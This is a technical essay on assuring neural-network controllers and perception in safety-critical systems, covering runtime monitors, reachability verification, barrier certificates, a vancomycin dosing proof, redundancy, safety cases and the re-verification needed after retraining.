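With v = 20 m/s, b = 1 m/s², a = 0.5 m/s² and a check every half second, the right-hand side is 215 metres. The braking distance is 200 metres, and the other 15 cover the worst command the network could give before the next check. The train therefore stops in time even if the network always commands full power, and proving this requires no evidence about the network.

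Most machines have no such formula. Their monitors can instead use real-time reachability, which computes a set containing every state the machine could reach in the next moments. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this technique as a basis for switching decisions, provided the computation finishes in the time available. Engineers must design the switching rule separately for each system.

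Making each action safe may also not be enough. An aircraft that keeps abandoning its landing approach will eventually run out of fuel, even if each decision to go around was safe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters mostly check for local dangers such as collisions, and proposes also checking that a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission with its remaining resources.

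### When the monitor depends on the same perception

The train's guarantee assumes that the monitor receives the correct value of d. Suppose a neural network estimates d from camera images and reports 300 metres when the signal is 150 metres away. Because 300 is above the 215-metre threshold, the monitor does not switch to the safe controller, although the train already needs 200 metres to stop. The safe controller therefore takes over too late, even though the formula is correct and the brakes work.

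One remedy is to give the monitor a separate source, such as trackside beacons and a wheel sensor. Another is to set a limit on the camera network's error and design for it. If the network's estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than 20 metres, the monitor can take over at a reported 235 metres and the guarantee holds again. Such a limit is called a *perception contract*. It lets engineers prove that the system is safe without defining what a signal looks like in pixels.

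Somebody still has to show that the network keeps to its contract, and for a network that uses camera images this usually means statistical testing. At ten frames a second, a network that breaks its contract on one frame in 10,000 does so 3.6 times an hour on average. A useful proof about the system therefore has to allow for short violations, for example by showing that the train remains safe after half a second of wrong estimates.

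### Following the network and the machine together

Closed-loop verification calculates which states a machine can reach when a neural network controls it. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's commands for that set, applies the equations of motion to get the set of possible next states, and repeats. If none of these *reachable sets* touches a forbidden region, the system is safe for the period covered.

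The main difficulty is that errors build up. For example, a system might have one state variable x, which starts between −1 and 1, and a controller that adds u = −x/2 at each step, so x halves every time. A crude tool bounds u between −0.5 and 0.5, adds this range to that of x, and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps its range is about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001. Better tools track how u depends on x, usually with polynomials plus a bound on the remaining error.

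The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares such tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four of them (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) performed on 12 benchmarks. In the table, "proved" means that at least one tool proved the requirement, and "refuted" means that at least one found a violation.

| System | State variables | Requirement | Result |
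|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | Angle within limits from 0.5 to 1 s | Proved |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | No near collision in 10 s | Mixed |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | Stay within limits for 20 s, or reach a target within 5 s | Proved for all three controllers |
| Simple car | 4 | Reach a target within 10 s | Proved |
| Double pendulum | 4 | Stay within limits for up to 1 s | One controller proved, one refuted |
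| Robot navigation | 4 | Avoid an obstacle and be at the goal after 6 s | Proved for both controllers |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Obey a speed limit for 40 s | Unsolved |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Almost still from 8 to 10 s | Proved only for a smaller starting set |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | Keep a safe distance for 5 s | Proved |
| Attitude control | 6 | Avoid an unsafe region for 3 s | Proved |
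| Quadrotor drone | 12 | Reach a set height and hold it, within 5 s | Proved |
| Aeroplane | 12 | Stay within limits for 2 s | Refuted |

The tools thus settled 10 of the 12 benchmarks, although they simplified the one on collision avoidance. Its specification lets the pilot respond to an advisory with any of several accelerations, but the tools assumed either the middle one every time or the worst one. With the middle acceleration, they proved safety for two of four initial climb rates and found near collisions for the other two. With the worst, they could prove safety for only one.

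The number of state variables does not reliably predict how hard a problem is to verify. CORA handled the 12-variable drone in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes and JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set a hundredth as wide in each direction. The docking problem has only four variables, but no tool solved it as posed. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its speed limit, which rises nonlinearly with distance. The starting set probably adds to the difficulty, because at the nearest permitted position the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so even a small overestimate exceeds it. JuliaReach proved the property after it halved the range of starting speeds.

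How developers train a network can affect verification time more than the choice of tool. For the navigation robot, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained the ordinary way, on single points, and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states.

These are still small problems. No network has more than 1,000 neurons, each receives the true state instead of a camera's estimate, and the longest period analysed is 40 seconds. The tools solved almost the same problems as in 2025, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some. The model must also match the product's timing. The immrax tool models every controller as reacting continuously, and under that assumption the single pendulum fails its requirement. But the three tools that modelled the controller as updating every 0.05 seconds proved that the pendulum meets the requirement.

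### Certificates for unlimited time

A reachable set computed for 20 seconds gives no information about the twenty-first. A *barrier certificate* removes the time limit. It is a function B of the state with three properties:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every permitted starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(next state) ≤ 0.

The system starts where B is at most zero and can never leave that region, so it never becomes unsafe. Each property concerns at most one step, so errors don't build up. A Lyapunov function V instead shows that the system settles at a target. V is zero there, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. For the system that halves x, V = x² works, because each step divides V by four.

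A certificate can also serve as the switching rule in a simplex architecture. The monitor lets the network act as long as its command keeps B at or below zero.

Finding B or V is the hard part. Researchers now often train a second network to represent the function and use a verifier to check its properties. The networks in the cersyve benchmark are certificates of this kind. According to Ladner and colleagues, they cover nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and each task has a pre-trained and a fine-tuned certificate. The verifiers found counterexamples for half of the problems, so training alone is not enough to ensure that the properties hold.

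In the competition's drone benchmark, each problem covers a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, so the 68 proofs establish stability only where the rings join up without a gap. The benchmark also replaces the drone's real equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. This makes verification easier, but somebody would have to bound the difference between the two before the proofs could apply to an actual drone.

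### From a network property to a system proof

Closed-loop tools analyse everything at once. The alternative is to find a property of the network that is sufficient for system safety, verify it separately, and use it as a lemma. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, divide such a proof into three parts:

1. Any controller with property Φ keeps the system safe.
2. Any network with property Ξ, together with the code that converts its inputs and outputs, has property Φ.
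3. This particular network has property Ξ.

People prove the first part in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, and use a network verifier for the third. The second part is easy to get wrong because Φ describes quantities in metres, while Ξ describes the rescaled numbers that enter the network. With Vehicle, the engineer writes Φ once, and the tool translates it for training, the verifier and the proof assistant.

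Their example is a car on a road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. Its sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres (in effect, a perception contract), and the wind changes by at most 1 unit per step. The network sees the current reading s and the previous one r, and outputs a change in sideways speed, u. It must satisfy

|u + 2s − r| < 1.25 whenever |s| and |r| are at most 3.25

Without steering or wind, the car would keep drifting at the same rate, so its next position would be twice the current position minus the previous one. The controller adds u to this, and the wind adds at most 1. Sensor errors can shift 2s − r by at most 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, which is still on the road. The next reading is then below 3.25, so the same argument applies to every later step. In the query that Vehicle sends to the verifier, 3.25 metres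 becomes 0.90625.

The proof assistant cannot check the third part itself, so it relies on Vehicle's report that the verifier succeeded. Daggitt and colleagues proved the translations for training and for the verifier correct, but not the translation for the proof assistant. They call the example a toy and note that the approach is hard to apply to computer vision, where nobody can write down Φ.

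### A dosing controller for vancomycin

Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, applied the method to dosing vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too little fails to cure the patient, and too much can damage the kidneys. Every 12 hours, their network recommends a dose based on the drug concentration in the blood, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons.

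After a dose, the concentration rises to a peak and then falls. Let g be the height of that peak per unit of dose, which depends on how quickly the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug and on the volume it spreads through. If c is the current concentration and f(c) the recommended dose, the network must satisfy

c + g × f(c) ≤ C_safe for every c from 0 to C_safe

Suppose the safe limit is 20 mg per litre, the current concentration is 14, and each 100 mg adds at most 1.5. The dose may then be at most 400 mg. Since g is fixed for each patient, the condition is linear in the dose, and the verifier Marabou can check it.

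The rest of the proof is done in the proof assistant Rocq. Doses are far enough apart that each one peaks before the next, so the amount left over from earlier doses is already falling when the network chooses a new one, and the new dose cannot lift the total above the limit. By induction, this holds for any number of doses. A closed-loop tool could not have shown this by computing reachable sets step by step.

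Several things remain trusted or unproved:

- Rocq accepts the network property as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou or Vehicle could invalidate the theorem.
- The proof takes the measured concentration and the patient's g as exact. If the drug spreads through a volume 20% smaller than assumed, a dose meant to bring the concentration from zero to 20 would bring it to 25.
- The model treats the body as one uniform volume and the drug as a pill. For severe infections, hospitals normally give vancomycin by drip, because the gut absorbs very little of it.
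- As published, the total adds up only the doses that the system gives. Any drug already in the blood affects the first dose but is missing from the total. The same induction would probably cover it, since that amount is falling too.
- The theorem does not rule out doses too small to work. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats them.

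Sirman and colleagues describe an earlier approach, VerSAILLE, which starts from a control rule already proved safe for unlimited time and derives from it the property that a network must satisfy. Its developers demonstrated it on the more familiar problem of airborne collision avoidance, where the ten standard properties do not account for time.

### How independent are two networks?

Redundancy is the other classic way to limit the harm of an error. If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. If a tenth of each channel's failures are shared, both fail together about once in 10,000:

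0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

The shared failures make the pair a hundred times worse than the independent calculation suggests.

Running two copies of the same network protects only against hardware faults, such as a flipped bit in memory. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) therefore concentrates on two different networks, with a voter that compares their outputs. When the outputs disagree, the voter reports "undecided", and the system needs a safe fallback.

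The classic test of independence used ordinary programs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to make a missile-defence decision, working separately from the same specification. They ran each program on a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, notably in geometric calculations.

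*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 combinations of AI system, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

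Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million inputs and a majority vote among three failed on 131, a threefold improvement. About two-thirds of all possible trios never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on fewer than one input, an improvement of several hundredfold.

Neural networks may well be worse, because their training data take the place of the specification and networks trained on similar data share its gaps. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) measured the correlation between the failures of two image classifiers. It was lowest on the images about which the networks were least certain, at 0.23 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.25 for handwritten characters, which was still too high to treat the failures as independent. For two channels with the same failure probability p and correlation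 ρ, the chance that both fail is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each network fails with probability p = 10⁻³ and their failures have correlation ρ = 0.23, both fail together with probability of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. The correlation could be different for networks that fail this rarely, but it would have to be below about 0.001 for the probability of a joint failure to come near one in a million.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) also found substantial shared errors in their insurance-industry study, *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, particularly when models had the same algorithm, training data or foundation model (a large pre-trained model that developers adapt). They expect the problem to grow as more developers start from the same few foundation models. Even very different networks can fail together if they share a sensor. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical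 control software* (2019) notes that one sensor fault could make every network misclassify in the same way, and found no method in the literature it reviewed that could identify such common causes and defend against them.

Measuring the shared fraction, meaning the fraction of one channel's failures in which the other also fails, doesn't save any testing. Suppose testers examine 30 failures of one channel and find that the other was right every time. By the rule of three, the shared fraction is below a tenth with 95% confidence. If the first channel fails once per 1,000 demands, this supports a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁴. But collecting those 30 failures takes about 30,000 demands, and that many demands without a joint failure would have supported the same figure. Claiming a lower rate requires a physical reason to expect independent failures, such as a radar that works in fog that blinds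 the camera.

### Does a good architecture make proof about the network unnecessary?

At a seminar in April 2024, safety engineers and researchers from the car, rail and aviation industries debated this question. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report broad agreement that formal methods are poorly suited to networks with very many inputs. The participants thought it more promising to treat the network as a black box and rigorously model the monitors and safety wrappers around it.

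The vancomycin case supports placing a limiter outside the network. A few lines of conventional code could cap every dose at (C_safe − c)/g. The theorem would then hold for any network that never recommends a negative dose, without a network verifier. Verifying the network would still show that the cap is never needed, but the patient's safety would no longer depend on that.

The surrounding architecture can also make a safety target feasible to test. Suppose a function is allowed one dangerous failure per 10⁷ hours, and a safeguard stops all but one in 1,000 of the network's dangerous errors. The network is then allowed one dangerous error per 10⁴ hours, a rate that 30,000 hours of testing without such an error can support. However, the one-in-1,000 figure has to hold for the errors the network actually makes, so it depends on the monitor's miss rate and on any causes of failure that the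 network and safeguard share.

The argument against relying on architecture is that perception often lacks the simple measurement, simple rule and harmless alternative that both examples have. Nobody can write a simple rule for recognising a pedestrian, for example. Troubitsyna and colleagues report doubts that rule-based monitors are possible for some components, and warn that monitors may restrict a system too much. Conventional safeguards that work in a factory may not work on open roads. They also remove much of the network's ability to handle new situations, which is usually the reason for using it. It is also unclear how a system should resolve disagreements between a network and its monitor.

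There may be no safe alternative to using the network's output. A train can stop, and a pump can withhold a dose for a while. An aircraft on approach can go around if it has enough fuel, but if a network controls the elevator, something has to keep controlling it until the aircraft lands.

The surrounding architecture therefore makes proof about the network unnecessary for control functions in which trusted sensors measure the danger and a simple controller can avert it. For perception, developers still have to show either that the network rarely breaks a perception contract or that a second channel fails for different reasons, but they no longer have to show that the network is right about every image.

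Camera-steered taxiing, already a verification benchmark, would be a good place to test this. The motion has only two main state variables, well within the range of the closed-loop tools, and the aircraft can stop. Researchers could fix a contract for the camera network in advance and prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway even if the network violates the contract for up to one second. A fleet could then record camera images alongside precise satellite positions to count violations lasting more than one second. Assessors would then only have to judge whether those violations are rare enough.

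## How is the evidence combined, and what survives a change?

A proof about small changes to an image, a test error rate and a monitor's miss rate are different kinds of evidence, and none alone shows that a product is safe. The maker combines them in a safety case, which divides a claim about the product into smaller claims until each can be supported by a piece of evidence. When the network changes, the maker must work out which evidence is still valid.

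### Building a safety case with AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, is one of the most detailed methods for assuring learned components. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the six stages of AMLAS to a neural network that detects stop signs in camera images for a self-driving car.

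| Stage | Stop-sign example | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Detect any sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames; report a false sign in under 1% of frames; place signs to within 1.2 metres | The vehicle's hazard analysis is complete |
| 2. Requirements for the network | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 in all listed levels of rain, fog, glare, light, damage and obstruction | The score captures the safety requirements, and the list of conditions is sufficient |
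| 3. Data | UK signs only; every viable combination of conditions | A different camera is comparable, and synthetic rain can fill gaps |
| 4. Learning | Start from a network trained for a truck and choose among many candidates | The truck's scenes are similar enough |
| 5. Verification | Independent tests on difficult images; proofs for simulated fog | The images and the fog model represent real conditions |
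| 6. Deployment | Repeat the verification on the car's computer; plan the monitoring | The developers have listed every assumption that could fail in service |

At each stage, developers fill in a template for part of the argument, a diagram that links each claim to the evidence below it and has separate symbols for assumptions and justifications. The process produces 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system.

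The templates make judgements easy to find, but somebody still has to check them. Mean average precision, for example, combines how many real signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well it places them. A detector that found the sign in 90% of frames, placed it well and never gave a false report would score 0.90. It would meet the stage 2 requirement but not the 95% required in stage 1. Paterson and colleagues say that developers must justify the stage 2 threshold against the original requirements, which they could not do in this case.

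The 95% detection rate also doesn't show whether the misses are spread across many signs or concentrated on a few. The car sees each sign in many frames, so an occasional miss does no harm. But a detector could also reach 95% by finding 19 of every 20 signs in every frame and missing the other in all of them, and the car would then drive past one stop sign in 20 without stopping.

### A proof, a test and a monitor for one claim

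The hazard is that the car enters a junction without stopping, so a better claim would count whole approaches to a junction, for instance "the car fails to recognise a stop sign in time on at most one approach in 1,000". The table uses invented results to show how three pieces of evidence might support this claim.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Assumption that links it to the hazard |
|---|---|---|
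| Proof | In each of 500 pictures, the detector finds the sign at every simulated fog level up to 0.5 | Real fog within the ODD looks like simulated fog below 0.5 |
| Test | No late detection on 6,000 independent approaches, so the rate is below 1 in 2,000 (95% confidence) | Approaches in service resemble the test, and the scoring found every late detection |
| Monitor | A warning on all 60 test approaches outside the ODD, so it misses fewer than 5% (95% confidence) | At most 1% of real approaches are outside the ODD, in conditions like those tested, and the driver responds to the warning in time |

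If the car runs the sign every time the monitor misses, the total is:

1/2,000 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 1/1,000

The proof supports the test's assumption, because 6,000 approaches cannot include every density of fog, but it does not appear in this sum. Each of the two statistical limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so both are correct with at least 90% confidence. That figure does not account for doubt about the assumptions in the last column, and that doubt is probably larger.

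### Can anyone calculate confidence in the whole argument?

The obvious approach is to estimate the probability that each supporting claim is true and combine the estimates. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe two rules that they used to recommend:

confidence in the conclusion = product of the confidences in its supporting claims (if they are independent)
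doubt about the conclusion ≤ sum of the doubts about its supporting claims

If an argument rests on 34 items of evidence, each with 99% confidence, multiplying the confidences gives 71% for the whole argument, and adding up the doubts gives at least 66%. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, because the results are always very low and hardly depend on how the argument is built. Their new method distinguishes claims that cover different circumstances from claims that support the same conclusion in different ways, which should increase confidence in it. If two arguments for the same conclusion each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1% when their flaws are independent, but it can be as high as 10% when they share a flaw, such as relying on the same unrepresentative images.

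The most thorough criticism of such calculations is a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016). Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve techniques and found counterexamples to nine; for the other three, they had no suitable worked example to build on. In one argument covering 21 hazards, they replaced the good evidence about one hazard with mostly unfavourable evidence, and the calculated support for "all hazards are under control" fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. When they described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system, the support fell to 0.08. With another technique, cutting confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe from 90% to 86%.

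The evidence in favour was weak. It included an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a technique would make assessments more accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids the counterexamples. That is worthwhile, but Graydon and Holloway also suggest testing whether different assessors get similar results, whether harmless changes in how an argument is written affect the result, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents. Until a method passes such tests, its numbers are better for finding the weak parts of an argument than for deciding whether to approve a product.

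### Recording doubts and answering them

Bloomfield and Rushby themselves treat the calculation as secondary. In their approach, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), assessors search systematically for *defeaters*, reasons the argument might be wrong, and record the answer to each. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a test drive on which the car ran a stop sign. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the discovery that every sign on the test route was new and clean.

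The developer must either answer each defeater or show that the remaining risk is negligible. To answer the defeater about clean signs, the developer might test another 6,000 approaches to a realistic mix of signs. The argument is finished when no credible new information would change the conclusion. This standard is hard to meet for a camera network, because such information is easy to think of.

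The method also leaves important decisions to its users. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied it to an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and found that practitioners had to set their own thresholds for how strong the evidence must be. Still, a recorded doubt has a practical advantage over a percentage because an engineer can investigate it.

### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

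The direct evidence for learned components looks thin. Developers have used AMLAS for products including a sepsis treatment adviser, a wildfire alert system and pedestrian emergency braking. Paterson and colleagues say this gives some evidence that the method is applicable. Their further case studies will examine whether it produces a clear safety case, which is a different question from whether it prevents accidents.

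The older history explains why people adopted safety cases, but not how well they work. Graydon and Holloway trace them to a British committee in the 1970s, which concluded that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and soon went out of date. Aviation's excellent safety record under its process standards is encouraging, but pilot training, maintenance and accident investigation also contributed, and there is no similar fleet built without such standards to compare it with.

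Directly comparing products with and without safety cases would require a lot of data. Suppose that products without a safety case have one serious accident per 1,000 years of operation and that a safety case halves the rate. Researchers would need about 46,000 years of operation in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Graydon and Holloway note that accidents are rare and that safety arguments are usually confidential.

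A quicker experiment would test whether safety cases help people find errors. Researchers could plant flaws in the evidence for a realistic product, such as a missing hazard or test images from the wrong camera. Some reviewers would receive the evidence as an AMLAS safety case and others as ordinary reports. Comparing the share of flaws each group found would show whether the safety case's argument helps reviewers find more flaws than the evidence alone, though not whether it prevents accidents.

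### Why retraining resets much of the evidence

When conventional software is changed, reviewers can trace which other parts depend on the changed lines. But retraining a neural network can change every weight, so adding a thousand foggy images to the training data may also alter its outputs in clear weather.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two networks of the same design, trained on the same ImageNet photographs from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences are new errors, replacing one network with the other would turn a correct answer into a wrong one on about one image in 19. Yan and colleagues call these changes *negative flips*. Even replacing a much older network with a far more accurate one caused negative flips on 3% of images.

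Negative flips, where the new network gets wrong an example that the old one got right, are dangerous because the surrounding system may rely on the old network's strengths. Yan and colleagues reduced them by penalising the new network for departing from the old one, especially on examples that the old one got right. On ImageNet, this usefully cut the rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, which is still about one image in 43, while the new network's overall error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%.

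How much evidence survives depends on what changed:

| Evidence | After retraining | After a change of camera, with the same weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Holds if the network has the same task | Needs a check for new sensor faults |
| Test images | Usable, but weaker with each reuse | May no longer resemble the inputs |
| Test results | Rerun the tests | Collect new images and rerun |
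| Proofs about the network | Prove again | Hold, but perhaps for the wrong images |
| Monitor's threshold | Set again if the monitor reads the network's internal values | Set again |
| Service record | Describes the old network | Describes the old camera |
| Proof about a limiter outside the network | Holds | Holds if the limiter does not use the camera |

The last row gives another reason to put safeguards outside the network. For example, a conventional program that caps a drug dose needs no new proof when the network changes.

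### Reusing old proofs

A branch-and-bound verifier spends much of its time finding the right case splits. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) save the splits from the old network's proof, discard those that helped little and start the new proof from the rest. For the earlier example network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the original proof computed five bounds to arrive at three closed cases. After a slight change in the weights, the verifier could start with those three cases. It still computes a new bound for each, so reusing the splits does not weaken the proof.

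The tool IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu networks. The speedup depends strongly on how much the weights change. The table gives the range of speedups across five image classifiers. A value below 1 means reuse was slower.

| Change to the weights | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Rounded to 16-bit integers | 1.87 to 4.43 |
| Rounded to 8-bit integers | 1.25 to 2.02 |
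| Random change of 2% | 1.29 to 1.97 |
| Random change of 5% | 0.57 to 1.57 |
| Random change of 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 |

At 10%, reuse was slower for four of the five networks. Training again from new random weights would probably make the old splits useless, because a neuron in the new network may not do the same job as its counterpart in the old one. *MUC-G4* (2025), which also reuses parts of old proofs, found that these parts carried over better to networks with rounded weights than to networks with connections removed. If the network stays the same and only the question becomes narrower, more of the old work remains valid. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports speedups of up to 1.9 times in this case.

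Another approach is to prove that the new network behaves almost like the old one. As with rounding errors, the old proof carries over if its margin is at least as large as the greatest difference between the two outputs. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) develops a version of this for classifiers that covers large parts of the input space instead of small regions around chosen examples. The approach suits a network that has been compressed to fit a small computer. It is less suitable when retraining is meant to correct the old network's mistakes, because a proof of equivalence would fail wherever the correction worked.

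Developers can also try to preserve the proven properties during retraining. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) presents a method that does this using the certificates from earlier proofs, and reports that the method effectively maintained verified correctness on ACAS Xu and three other data sets. The properties are likely to survive but not guaranteed to, so the developer should still run the verifier after retraining.

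These savings matter less for small networks. The best tools already check each standard ACAS Xu property in under two minutes, so a developer can prove them all again. Tests on stored images are also quick to repeat. The service record is much harder to replace, because a new network's record has to come from its own time in service.

### Approving changes in advance

If every update needed a new approval, manufacturers might leave known errors in place. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) offers makers of medical devices an alternative. The plan describes the intended modifications and the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the covered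 changes without a new marketing application for each. Some modifications still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

For example, the maker of a network that finds collapsed lungs in X-rays might plan to retrain it every three months as hospitals buy new scanners. The plan could require the new version to miss no more cases than the old one on any type of scanner, and set a limit on negative flips among the most urgent cases.

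This approach shifts much of the regulator's trust from a particular network to the procedure for testing its successors, so that procedure has to remain sound over many updates. Each test gives a substandard version another chance to pass, as happens when developers test many candidate networks and keep one that passes. Each test therefore has to be stricter than a one-off approval would require. It should also use new cases, or developers will gradually fit the network to the test.

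Approving a change in advance is harder to justify when the original evidence included years of service. A plan can specify how to repeat a test, but not how the new version will behave in rare situations the test does not cover.

### What data from service can add

The National Academies find little in the research literature, standards or engineering practice about evaluating machine-learning systems in operation. They also warn that small changes to the data, configuration or environment can have very large effects. Service records are therefore valuable, but only if they contain the right details.

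Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Their example is an adjudicated log of 50,000 decisions, with two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. A simple statistical limit then puts the rate of missed dangers below 1.3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If the log recorded four failures without distinguishing the two types, a cautious assessor might count all four as missed dangers, which raises the limit to 1.8 in 10,000. But their Bayesian analysis shows that even conservative use of coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

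Deciding whether an intervention was necessary is also difficult. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Assessors have to work out what would have happened without the intervention, usually by simulation, and the answer depends on the model they use.

Salako and Muhammad also cite methods for carrying over some confidence from an old version's record to a new version, on the assumption that the change was an improvement. Negative flips make that assumption risky, since a network can improve on average but get worse at the cases that matter most. A more cautious option, from the same line of research, is to introduce a system in stages, so that evidence of safe operation builds up before exposure increases.

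To check the original claims, incident reports would have to test the assumptions behind them. For the stop-sign example, the maker would need to record:

- the version of the network and the camera
- the number of stop signs the cars approached, including uneventful approaches
- the fog, light and condition of the sign on each approach
- whether the detector missed the sign or reported one that was not there
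- whether the monitor gave a warning, and whether the driver or another system prevented harm

Accident reports alone would not reveal most of the stop signs that a detector misses. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each pass five stop signs a day makes about 1.8 million approaches a year, so a limit of one miss in 1,000 allows about 1,800 missed signs. If drivers correct 99% of these misses, only about 18 would result in a car running the sign, and fewer still in a crash. The maker could find the other misses by comparing the detector's log with an accurate map of stop signs.

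Reports also need room for problems that fit no listed category. Paterson and colleagues describe a new hazard that emerged after a prostate cancer system was deployed. The network correctly identified cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue on the map it showed to doctors. A log that recorded only right and wrong classifications would have counted that case as a success.
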